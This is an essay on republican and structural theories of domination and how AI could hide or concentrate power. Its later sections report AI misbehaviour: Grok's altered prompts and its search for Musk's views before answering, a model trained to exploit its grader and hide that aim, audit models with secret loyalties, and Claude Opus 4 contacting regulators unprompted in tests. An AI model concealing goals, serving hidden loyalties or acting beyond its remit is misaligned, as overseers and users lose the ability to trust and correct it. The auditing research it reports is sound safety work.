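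Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that ordinary negative liberty can explain what is wrong with having a master, as long as one considers which combinations of actions are open to a person and how likely it is that someone will prevent them. A slave may be able to insult his master today or visit the next village tomorrow, but he probably can't do both, because of how his master would react. Negative liberty already counts the loss of that combination as a loss of freedom, so they see no need for a separate concept. Where there is no chance of interference, they think no freedom is lost. Kramer's example is a gentle giant who is strong enough to terrorise his neighbours but wants only to live in peace.

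Pettit answers that one can reduce the chance of interference either by improving the master's character or by taking away his power, and that republicans want the second. This shows that the two theories recommend different remedies, but not why the choice should matter if the risk is equally low. Part of the reason is that a small risk adds up over time. If a kind ruler has a 1% chance each year of turning cruel or being replaced by someone cruel, the chance that this happens within fifty years is about 40%. So on Carter and Kramer's view too, people who live under unchecked power for a long time can expect to lose a lot.

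The theories differ most over a ruler who is certain to stay kind. Carter and Kramer would say that his subjects lose nothing, while republicans judge his power by what he could do. No evidence could settle which theory is right about such a ruler, but none is known to have existed. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) turns the republican idea into a formal measure of what a person can still secure whatever an AI adviser tells him.

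Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), objects that possible interference is everywhere. A strong passer-by could knock you down, and three of your neighbours could lock you in a cellar. If the mere possibility of interference made you unfree, nearly everyone would dominate you, and the kindly master would be no different from the rest. Marilyn Friedman has made a similar point about persuasive people, who could talk the gullible out of their savings. Kolodny thinks the slave's inferiority to another person explains what is wrong with slavery better than his exposure to that person's will does.

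Pettit can reply that the passer-by would go to prison, so he can't interfere with impunity. Pettit accepts the awkward consequence that where there is no law, even a loving mother dominates her children. Lovett adds that domination requires dependence. A slave depends on his master because he cannot leave, but you can avoid a passer-by by crossing the street. Staff who could quickly find equally good jobs depend little on their employer.

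These answers work for the passer-by, but less well for the police or for a majority of citizens who might combine to set the law aside. Republicans can say that people who could combine but haven't are not a single agent, and that so many people would find it hard to act together. But this reply assumes that a would-be tyrant needs other people's cooperation. Someone with enough obedient AI systems would not, so his power would be much more like the master's than the crowd's.

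The legal theorist Vincent Chiao holds that slavery is wrong because the law describes the slave as a lesser person. By that standard, little is objectionable in the Apex scenario, because the law still treats the executives and everyone else as equals. Anyone who thinks the scenario is badly wrong therefore has a reason to doubt that legal rank is all that matters.

### Domination with no dominator

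According to Pettit and Lovett, only an agent can dominate, though the agent may be a group, such as a company or a state. Lovett supports this with a story about a society where the law permits slavery but nobody owns slaves. Later, people import slaves, and eventually the masters repent and free them. The law stays the same throughout, but Lovett expects readers to agree that there is domination only while there are masters. If so, a law can make domination possible but cannot itself dominate.

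The story proves less than Lovett thinks. Before the slaves arrive, nobody is there to suffer under the law, so his opponents can agree that it does not yet dominate anyone. After the masters repent, the freed people live in a country where someone could lawfully own them again, so they may still be dominated even though nobody currently owns them.

Gwilym David Blunt describes a harder case, in which a legislator builds automatons to force one group to serve another, makes them impossible to reprogram, and dies. The dead legislator cannot dominate anyone. Blunt assumes the machines are too simple to be agents, and the favoured group neither wrote the rules nor can change them. If this is domination, the system itself must be the dominator. When Blunt proposed the case in 2015, its lesson was that domination without agents is conceivable but would not be practicable any time soon.

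Structural theorists think that domination without interference or an identifiable dominator is already common, though they disagree about how large a role a dominator must play. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Iris Marion Young described people as dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they cannot do the same in return. Others may set those conditions directly or only through the structural consequences of their own actions.

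In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) considers a gunman in a park who could overpower men and women alike. Because the society is sexist, he would reliably be punished only for attacking a man. She concludes that he does not dominate the men in the park, but that the women suffer from what she calls systemic domination, whether or not a mugger turns up. Her account also helps answer Kolodny's objection, because she counts the power to interfere as domination only where the social order gives one side a weaker standing.

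In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis keeps the dominator but adds a third party, the regulator, meaning the roles and norms that uphold one side's power over the other. He argues that the dominators under capitalism hold power collectively without acting jointly. In a post about the article, he recalls Jean Renoir's film *The Grand Illusion*, in which French prisoners and their German gaolers are decent people caught up in a war that none of them is to blame for.

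William Clare Roberts goes further in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), reading Marx's *Capital* as a theory of impersonal domination. People who must sell something to live depend on what countless others choose to buy, and at what price. Nobody controls the combined result of these choices or has to justify it. Employers are subject to this domination too, and they pass the pressure on to their workers.

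Lukes and Clarissa Hayward have a similar disagreement about power in *Nobody to shoot* (Lukes and Hayward 2012). He thinks the powerful must be actors whom one can reasonably hold responsible, while she thinks a theory of power should also cover unequal constraints that people could remedy.

### A rota nobody chose

Suppose Ana stacks shelves in a town where every shop uses scheduling software. The software moves shifts at short notice and offers fewer hours to people who turn shifts down. It arrived at this rule by searching for the cheapest rota, and no manager chose it. Each shop bought the software because its competitors' wage bills had fallen. Ana can resign, but any other shop in town would treat her the same way.

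Suppose software sets a shelf-stacker's rota. On Pettit's and Lovett's view, whether she is dominated depends on whether somebody could treat her differently at will. If her manager can override the rota and answers to no one, he dominates her even if he never overrides it. If a single company supplies the software to every shop in town and could change the rule with an update, its directors have power over every shelf-stacker there.

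But perhaps a shop that offered steadier hours would go bankrupt, and any supplier that changed the rule would lose its customers. Then nobody can interfere with Ana at will, at least through the rota, so what she suffers is not domination, though it might still be unjust. Her employer may still dominate her by being free to sack her. Pettit thinks markets need not dominate anyone, but republicans recognise that people who can't meet their basic needs may have to submit to an employer's arbitrary power.

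Young would count Ana as dominated because the shops together set the conditions of her working life while she has no comparable say over theirs. Gädeke would ask whether shelf-stackers have a weaker standing than their employers in law and custom, whoever manages this shop. In Vrousalis's terms, the shop owners dominate Ana, and the regulators are the norms and roles that uphold the owners' power, possibly including labour law and the habits of the trade. Roberts would say the market dominates both Ana and her manager.

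The choice between these accounts affects what Ana should ask for. If her manager is the problem, she needs a right to appeal against her rota. If no shop can afford to change alone, her appeal will fail even if her manager is sympathetic, and she needs a law or a union agreement that covers every shop in the town. In that second case, the structural accounts describe her situation better, whether or not "domination" is the right word for it.

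However, structural domination can exist without concentrated power. If many suppliers and shops are under the same competitive pressure, no actor can decide Ana's hours for the whole town, and this is closer to a power shift. But if one supplier has won the entire market without planning to, its power over her hours is an emergent concentration.

### Whether automation removes the master

If only agents can dominate, governments might reduce domination by replacing officials with machines. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, defend this idea for decisions about how to apply the law, such as who gets a traffic ticket or bail. They give three reasons:

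1. Automated systems have no will or intentions, so on Pettit's account, they cannot dominate anyone.
2. They follow rules without discretion, so people depend less on the will of officials and can better predict decisions.
3. Nobody's fate depends on a machine's mood or on whether he showed it enough deference. This serves the goals of Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

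Automation can appeal to people subject to an official's discretion, such as a police officer's power to search people on "reasonable suspicion". One objection is that the machine may simply carry out its designer's will. Sparks and Jayaram reply that rules laid down in advance are still better than case-by-case whim. They also accept that automation promotes non-domination only if the people's representatives introduce the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it weighs only factors that everyone can accept. A bank's lending algorithm that customers cannot challenge, for example, would just carry out the bankers' will.

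The conditions matter a great deal because automation transfers discretion rather than removing it. If a government automates the work of ten thousand officials, each decision may depend less on somebody's mood, but the people who write the rules gain control over all the decisions at once. Automation can therefore reduce petty domination while concentrating power. The first reason is also weaker now, because Sparks and Jayaram set aside AI with something equivalent to a will as remote from their concerns, and companies have since begun to offer AI agents that pursue goals over many steps. It is unclear whether such systems have a will in Pettit's sense.

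Citizens in the Apex scenario can see no ruler to bow to and probably feel no fear, so they would pass an eyeball test based on how people feel, but they fail Pettit's version if they have reason to fear a power they don't know about. Sparks and Jayaram admit to some unease about being sentenced by a machine, even justly. People can complain about an automated decision, but they can't usefully blame or resent the machine, and its designer can often claim not to have foreseen the result. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that being able to blame officials gives people a way to influence them, and that automation weakens this influence.

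Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media already dominate people. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't give away the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but like the slave who flatters his master, he changes his behaviour to prevent interference. The example is weak because Hamilton follows Pettit in counting interference as objectionable only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and an advertiser who spoils a surprise does not intend to do that.

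Hamilton's political examples are stronger because they involve identifiable people who had a choice. Elon Musk agreed to demands from Turkey's leaders to censor some content on X before an important election, and Turkish voters could not hold him to account. OpenAI blocked a man from using its service to run a chatbot as a candidate for mayor. That was perhaps sensible, but a private company had effectively removed a candidate from a ballot. Hamilton acknowledges research that eases some fears about social media's effects, but he thinks the companies' power to influence people is already a wrong.

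Hamilton argues that users cannot easily escape this domination by closing their accounts. Leaving would often mean giving up email and much else that they need for work, and they would still live under politicians chosen by people who use the platforms. He concedes that newspapers and television raise a similar problem, which shows how easily the idea of domination extends to every powerful institution. His remedy is what Pettit calls antipower, the means to hold the powerful to account, which ranges from better controls for users to supranational institutions that could regulate multinational companies.

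Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the argument to an AI far more intelligent than any human. Many people who worry about such a system want to make sure that it cares about human welfare. Sparrow replies that even then, people would be like the pets of kind owners. He argues that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that its holder must justify its use and the people affected can stop it if they are not convinced. Those who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so its subjects could never stop it.

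Sparrow thinks that even if the AI's designers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, it would still dominate people because it could harm them if it wanted to. A design that made it impossible for the system ever to want to harm them would preserve their freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a design or that a system with such limits would still be an agent. His argument therefore depends largely on a fine distinction between never wanting to do something and being unable to want it. Pettit partly allows for this distinction, since he accepts that an inner obstacle as disabling as a deep neurosis could reduce domination. But someone would have to build that obstacle into the AI. If the builders could later alter it, people would have human masters instead of an artificial one. If nobody could alter it, any mistake about what people want would be permanent.

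### Who could change the rule

These disputes matter less in practice if an investigator asks who could change the rules in any arrangement and whether the people under those rules can make them do so. Neither question requires settling whether a market can dominate or whether an AI has a will.

| Arrangement | Who could change the rule? | Can those under it make them? |
|---|---|---|
| A slave and a kind master | The master | No |
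| Ana's rota, with one supplier | The supplier's directors | Only through a law or a union strong enough to bind the supplier |
| Ana's rota, with many competing firms | No firm alone; legislators, or a union that covers the whole town | Only if they can organise |
| A benefits algorithm that officials must explain and citizens can appeal against | Elected representatives | Yes, if appeals and elections work |
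| Apex AI's advice to citizens | The executives | No, because citizens don't know that there is anything to demand |
| A friendly superintelligence | The AI itself | No |

Pettit's account of contestation, people's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, makes the second question more specific. It requires that decision-makers give reasons the public can debate, that everyone have an equal opportunity to object, and that an impartial body hear the objections. A right to object that exists only on paper is not enough, so an investigator should find out how often people have used it successfully, and whether they won anything the rulers would have preferred to refuse. An order that has never faced a serious challenge has no such record, and its subjects may not find out whether they can change the rules until they want something the rulers don't want.

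## How a ruler could stay hidden behind AI systems

People can only demand that a ruler change the rules if they know who the ruler is. A ruler can avoid such demands by leaving the existing offices in place and letting other people fill them. Rulers did this long before computers. Historians can say what two of them, Augustus in Rome and Cosimo de' Medici in Florence, concealed and from whom.

### Two rulers behind republican offices

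In January 27 BC Augustus, who had won Rome's civil wars, announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people. The Senate still met, and Rome still elected consuls. In the *Res Gestae*, his account of his career, he claimed that from then on he had no more legal power than his colleagues in each office and surpassed everyone only in authority. But he kept command of the provinces that held most of the legions, and from 23 BC he had the powers of a tribune, including the veto, without holding the office.

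None of this hid the ruler. Augustus's face was on the coins, and the Senate named a month after him. The historian Cassius Dio says that during a food shortage in 22 BC, a crowd shut the senators in their meeting house and threatened to burn it down unless they made Augustus dictator, a title he then refused. The geographer Strabo, who lived under him, wrote that he had become lord of war and peace for life. Augustus disguised only the kind of power he held, probably more to spare the senators' pride than to deceive them. He was better at hiding how he made particular decisions. Dio, a senator two centuries later, complained that public business had once come before the Senate and people, but that the emperors kept most of it secret and nobody could check what they announced.

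Cosimo de' Medici, a banker who dominated Florence from 1434 until his death in 1464, came closer to hiding himself. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, note that he held the city's highest office for only three two-month terms and rarely gave a public speech. When people begged him to act, he typically ended the meeting with something like "Yes my son, I shall look into that". When Neri Capponi, another leading politician, once asked him to speak more clearly, Cosimo told Capponi to learn his language.

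To find out how such a passive man could control a city, Padgett and Ansell studied 215 politically prominent families. For 92 of them, they had data on nine kinds of relationship, including marriages, business partnerships, loans and friendships. The Medici's supporters were about as rich as their opponents, though a few more came from newly risen families. The two sides differed much more in how their members were connected. The opponents had married into one another's families so often that several could claim to lead. The Medici's followers had few ties to one another or to the rest of the elite except through the Medici, so their network looked like a star. On a scale of centralisation from 0 to 1, marriage ties scored 0.36 on the Medici side and 0.18 among their opponents, and economic ties scored 0.43 and 0.20.

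The star helped the Medici act together. When their chief opponent, Rinaldo degli Albizzi, summoned armed supporters to seize the government in 1434, only some came, and they drifted away as they saw others hesitate. The Medici's followers turned out at once, even though Cosimo was in exile in Venice.

It also hid what Cosimo wanted. Some of his followers were old patrician families, tied to him by marriage, and others were newly risen families, tied to him by business and loans. The two groups despised each other and rarely met, so each could believe that Cosimo was on its side. Padgett and Ansell call his style "robust action". He committed himself to nothing and answered requests, while other people tried to guess his wishes and serve them.

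Cosimo de' Medici's power in Florence was no secret, though he concealed his aims and his part in particular decisions, mostly from people outside his inner circle. Foreign princes went to his private palace to settle international business, which annoyed the officials they bypassed, and after his death the city formally named him father of his country. As Nicolai Rubinstein described in *The Government of Florence under the Medici* (1966), the regime also influenced which names went into the bags from which the city drew its highest officials. Citizens could watch the draw, but the regime had already helped determine who could be chosen.

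Padgett and Ansell's data explain how Cosimo de' Medici's party formed before 1434 better than how he governed during the next thirty years. Padgett and Ansell also doubt that he planned to take over the state. They think the party grew up around the Medici, who recognised its political potential only during a war with Milan in the 1420s.

Neither man was a fully hidden ruler, because each depended on governors, commanders or allied families who understood the arrangement. A fully hidden ruler would have to deceive such people or manage without them.

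### Four ways to rule through AI

The simplest way for a ruler to stay hidden is to write a model's instructions. A chatbot usually works under a system prompt, which the company places before every conversation and users normally don't see. Through training and product design, the company also sets the model's defaults, including which sources it searches, which options it mentions first and how it handles disputed questions. A few engineers and executives can change these instructions and defaults for millions of people at once. Users see only the answers, much as Florentines could see which names were drawn from the bag for public office but not who had put them in.

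A popular chatbot is also at the centre of a star-shaped network. Most people talk to it alone, so a company could in principle give tenants and landlords different reasons to support the same housing law. Cosimo could rely on his followers' contempt for one another to keep them from comparing notes, but a company has no such protection because any user can publish the chatbot's answers.

A ruler could also stay hidden by supplying the advice and drafts that officials use. The public sees a minister announce a policy, which she may sincerely regard as her own, but the supplier controls the model that summarised the evidence and proposed the options. A full record of who had proposed what would expose someone like Dahl's head of sales, but when an AI system drafts the policies, the supplier or the ministry holds much of that record. Freedom of information laws can reveal some of it. In March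 2025, *New Scientist* used the British law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Such records show what the model told a minister, but they can't show whether anyone had biased the answer.

An AI supplier gains little from slanting its advice if officials also consult civil servants, lobbyists and a competitor's model. Slanted advice therefore concentrates power only if one supplier serves most of the government and officials usually follow its drafts.

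People who control the strongest systems can also keep them for themselves. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some unreleased models internally, and that access to the best ones could become very limited if they grow more dangerous or competition weakens. The company's leaders, or a government that classifies the system, decide who may use it. The public sees the weaker product and may not know that a better one exists. Nobody has to slant any advice, because those with access plan, negotiate and invest better than everyone else, and outsiders may attribute their success to talent. Restricting a dangerous model can also be responsible, so a restriction alone is weak evidence of anyone's motives. Strong competition discourages companies from holding back their best models, because they lose customers to rivals that release theirs.

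The last route is an AI system with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve its users but favours the interests of a particular person or small group. 80,000 Hours compares such systems to human spies. It distinguishes them from military systems openly trained to obey a head of state instead of the law, because officials and judges could object to those. The person or group that a secretly loyal system served would control how it acted when their interests were at stake. It would look like an ordinary product to the public and to the ministers and generals who used it.

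This route would come closest to hiding a ruler completely, because it could deceive the kind of insiders who had to know about the arrangement under Augustus and Cosimo. It is also the most speculative route. 80,000 Hours says only that such loyalties may become possible as AI advances, and that outsiders would find them especially hard to detect if one company were far ahead of the rest.

### The Grok incidents

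Some evidence about the first route comes from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, which Musk also owns. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that the company had reversed it once users pointed it out.

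According to xAI, someone changed Grok's instructions again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated topics. Users noticed the same day. On 15 May xAI said that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised tighter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

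In July the company gave Grok new instructions, including one not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them well. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company removed posts and withdrew the instruction that day. It later blamed an update that was live for about 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

These attempts to influence Grok were crude and came to light within hours or days. Grok's replies were public and often absurd, so strangers could compare them, and no insider had to leak anything. But xAI did not name the employee responsible for the February change, and in May it did not say publicly who had made the change or why. If somebody senior had ordered either change, the company's explanation would have been just as hard for outsiders to check.

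In a fourth, less crude incident, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, a few days after xAI released the model in July. Before answering, it searched X for Musk's opinions, and the product displayed these searches to Willison. The system prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and had then looked up what the company or Musk thought. The company changed the prompt to discourage this. If this explanation is right, a model can defer to its owner without being told to, and investigators looking for a secret order would not find one.

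*The New York Times* looked for smaller changes by asking Grok a set of political questions under successive versions of its instructions. In September 2025 it reported that by 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. The newspaper could run this test partly because xAI had begun to publish Grok's prompts. If xAI had produced a similar shift through training, there would have been no changed instructions to read, and testers would have needed access to both the old and new models.

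The incidents therefore suggest that crude control of a public chatbot is hard to hide. They provide little evidence about subtle control, because nobody knows how many subtle changes people have missed. They also didn't test hidden rule, because Musk was world-famous, his ownership of Grok was public knowledge, and its users could easily switch to other chatbots.

### How many people have to know

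AI could make power easier to conceal by reducing the number of people involved in using it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. If AI systems did most of the work in such undertakings, which 80,000 Hours expects to become possible, far fewer people could later reveal what they knew.

Many more people can work on a secret than understand it. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, and the American public learned of the bomb only after the attack on Hiroshima. By then, Soviet spies inside the project had been passing its secrets to Moscow for years, so the bomb, like Cosimo's power, was hidden from the public but not from every rival.

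Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret lasts. He wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as the idea that NASA faked the moon landings, would require too many people to stay silent. If the number of insiders stays the same, his formula is:

*L* = 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

*L* is the probability that at least one insider has exposed the secret after *t* years, *N* is the number of insiders, and *p* is each insider's probability of exposing it in a given year. *φ* is the expected number of fatal leaks per year.

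Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals: the mass surveillance by America's National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic science. He assumed the probability of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal came out. For the NSA, with up to 30,000 insiders and six years of secrecy, this gives a *p* of about 4.09 in a million. Tuskegee gives nearly the same figure, but the FBI case, with 500 insiders, gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest estimate to be as generous as possible to the conspirators.

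With his formula, the probability that a secret comes out within ten years is:

| Number of insiders | With the lowest leak rate | With the highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33% | More than 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 2.4% |

The original paper's equations for groups whose members die or leave implied that the probability that a secret has already come out could fall over time, which is impossible. Some critics in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) attacked both these equations and the numbers Grimes put into them, which one called "completely unsupportable". In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the equations for groups that change in size. The leak rate of 4.09 in a million and the formula for groups of constant size did not change, so the figures in the table still follow from the model.

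The formula still caps *φ* at one leak per year, so a secret known to everyone in the country would have a 37% chance of surviving its first year. The cap hardly affects the result for ten people, but it makes large conspiracies look safer than they are.

More seriously, Grimes estimated the leak rate only from secrets that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody knows how many secrets were never exposed, so these three cases may be a biased sample. If many conspiracies have stayed hidden, Grimes's estimate is too high. Hagen also points out that Grimes counted the staff of whole institutions instead of the people in a position to know, which makes the estimate too low. If only 300 people at the NSA had known the secret, the same calculation would give a leak rate a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledged the possible bias from using exposed cases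 but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. Nobody can tell whether he was right without data on secrets that lasted.

The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than either percentage, because the expected number of leaks is roughly proportional to the number of insiders, whatever the leak rate. A ruler with ten accomplices can also choose them more carefully than one who needs ten thousand, though each of the ten would know more and probably have better proof.

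Having fewer accomplices would do much less to protect a secret if outsiders could discover it, a possibility Grimes left out of his model. Outsiders discovered what had happened to Grok, and it would have made no difference whether ten people at xAI had known or a thousand. A ruler who works through AI may have few human accomplices but must deploy systems that talk to millions of people, any of whom may notice something strange.

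AI systems could also expose a hidden ruler, because they can leave logs and some might report what they are helping to do. In tests that Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the model sometimes contacted regulators or journalists when it had email access, evidence of serious wrongdoing and instructions to act boldly. A hidden ruler would want systems that never made such reports, and someone would have to build and test those systems.

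### Who could find out

Competing companies have a motive to expose one another, and their engineers know what to look for. They can question a rival's public model as often as they like, though they can't normally inspect its internal workings. But the history of Florence suggests that rivals may fail to act even when one of them sees the danger. According to Machiavelli, whom Padgett and Ansell quote, Niccolò da Uzzano warned the other leading citizens early on about the popularity of Cosimo's father. They ignored him, partly because they envied him and wanted allies against him. AI companies could make the same mistake if they worried more about one another than about whichever one was gaining control of the government. And after a merger like the one in the Apex scenario, there might be no strong rival left to investigate. Foreign governments would still have a reason to, but the public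 might not believe them.

Whistleblowers have a harder task than Grimes's model implies, because it assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen shows that this wasn't true even in Grimes's own examples. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also tried to raise the alarm. Their claims got some coverage but did not stop the programme. Snowden succeeded because he brought documents. In the Tuskegee case, the health officials had described their study in medical journals. A group of black professionals sent two major newspapers an editorial denouncing the study, but nothing happened.

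Hagen concludes that a secret can survive even when many people outside the conspiracy know about it. It may be enough that most people don't believe the story or feel powerless to act on it. A hidden ruler could therefore survive some leaks, especially if the evidence consisted of model outputs with an innocent explanation. For example, a company could say that a slanted answer was a bug, which would often be true.

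Disclosure laws could make proof easier to get, but current ones mostly address other dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It defines these risks mainly as mass casualties or more than a billion dollars of damage, so an employee who revealed that a model was slanting its advice to ministers might not be protected. An American executive order of July 2025 is more relevant. Under it, companies that sell language models to federal agencies are expected to be open about any ideological judgements built into them, which they may do by disclosing system prompts or test results. This would help to catch another change like Grok's, but the company would not have to name the person who ordered it.

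Investigators can also examine the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue high scores from the automated system that graded its answers, even by exploiting that system's mistakes, and to conceal this aim. They then gave the model to four teams who knew neither the aim nor how the model had acquired it. Three teams, which could study the model's internal workings and training data, found the aim within three days. The fourth team could only converse with the model, much as a customer would, and did not find it.

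Automated auditors initially did much worse. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent working alone found the same hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) widened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not admit to when asked, including a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI investigator's success varied greatly between models, and tools that worked well in isolation often did not help it. The researchers had planted all of these behaviours, so they could check whether the investigator was right. Someone auditing a real product would not know whether there was anything to find, and a clean result might mean only that the auditor had missed something.

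The fourth team's failure is the most relevant to the case of a hidden ruler, because the public and most journalists have no better access than that team had. The company decides who else may study the model's internal workings and training data, and in this case its leaders would be the suspects. An internal audit could catch an engineer who had made the model loyal to himself, and 80,000 Hours considers audits and tighter internal security among the more promising remedies. But it warns that people in authority could remove safeguards that become inconvenient. To catch the executives, auditors would need access that the executives could not withdraw, permission to publish their findings, and a way to confirm that the model they had examined was the one the government was using.

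## How power can concentrate when nobody directs it

Auditors can expose a hidden ruler only if there is one. People could also lose their influence over companies and governments through a long series of separate decisions, each of them sensible for whoever made it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of this argument. They don't assume a coup, a sudden jump in AI's abilities or AI systems that conspire against people. In steps, the argument is:

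1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they also do so because they can't run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
3. AI could take over most of these roles, so institutions would need people much less.
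4. Competition rewards organisations that replace people and punishes those that hold back.
5. Once institutions can do without people, votes, strikes and boycotts lose much of their force too.
6. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others, until people can no longer recover their influence.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this claim is hard to judge, because nobody has seen a society without this need. History gives only partial tests. Plantation owners needed their slaves' labour, but this gave the slaves very little influence, so being needed is not enough to give a group influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them, so a group can keep its influence without being needed. However, pensioners live among workers who are often their children and who expect to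 retire themselves, whereas the argument is about a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

### The economy, the state and culture

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money by working, and companies produce what people will spend it on. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complicated ones. If AI could do nearly all mental work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A company that insisted on close human oversight would be slower than its rivals. Employers and students would also invest less in skills they expected AI to acquire, making people easier to replace.

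Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end, which they call absolute and relative disempowerment. In the absolute kind, people struggle to afford land, energy and even food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Only the relative kind could happen without anyone feeling oppressed, since people may grow richer through shares or government payments while their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing.

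States depend on people for taxes, security and the everyday work of law. A government that taxes workers has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and officials and judges can use their discretion. AI could weaken each of these checks. Armies have already begun to automate some of their work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American command programme in which AI is meant to sort and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. But commanders still make the decisions, and soldiers can still refuse to carry them out.

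The best historical evidence about states comes from rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Their governments can use the money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. But Norway is also rich in oil and has remained a democracy, probably in part because it was one long before it found the oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. It doesn't show that they could survive if the state stopped depending on its people for anything else, since Norway still needs its workers, soldiers and officials.

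Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote most songs, news and political arguments, and increasingly passed them on to one another, harmful ideas could survive without people to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about it ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now slip into the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, and companies usually adjust their products to prevent it, so it also shows people correcting an unwanted trend. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that larger cultural shifts would be harder to correct because they would change what people want.

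### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy government to protect people from the economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, shifts the burden onto the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also compares such governments to rentier states, and urges them to tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens. The tax might well protect people's incomes, but a state that lived on it would still have little financial need for its citizens.

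Companies made rich by AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines a world around 2049 in which governments keep rushing to rescue visibly collapsing industries and pay no attention to the slow decline in people's economic role.

These links between the economy, the state and culture could also work in people's favour. Voters who still controlled their government could use it to break up companies, and a public that disliked automated courts could elect people to stop them. The links therefore show that a decline in human influence in one area could spread if nobody corrected it early, not that a decline will happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios like this one also assume that AI will keep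 advancing without interruption.

### Dependence that people cannot undo

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected that AI would make it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force can try to prevent crime, or it can try to reduce the number of reported crimes. Trial and error works well for the second goal because the force can quickly see whether the number falls. But the number might fall because victims have stopped reporting crimes. Christiano imagined that companies, investors and legislators would have the same problem. For a while people would notice and choose better measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct. He called this "going out with a whimper", and thought there might be no moment at which everyone agreed that things had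 gone wrong.

Christiano described what might happen if researchers failed to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if researchers succeeded, because each system could do what its user asked while society as a whole moved away from what people want. Their claim is therefore broader than Christiano's, and the problem they describe would be harder to solve with better engineering.

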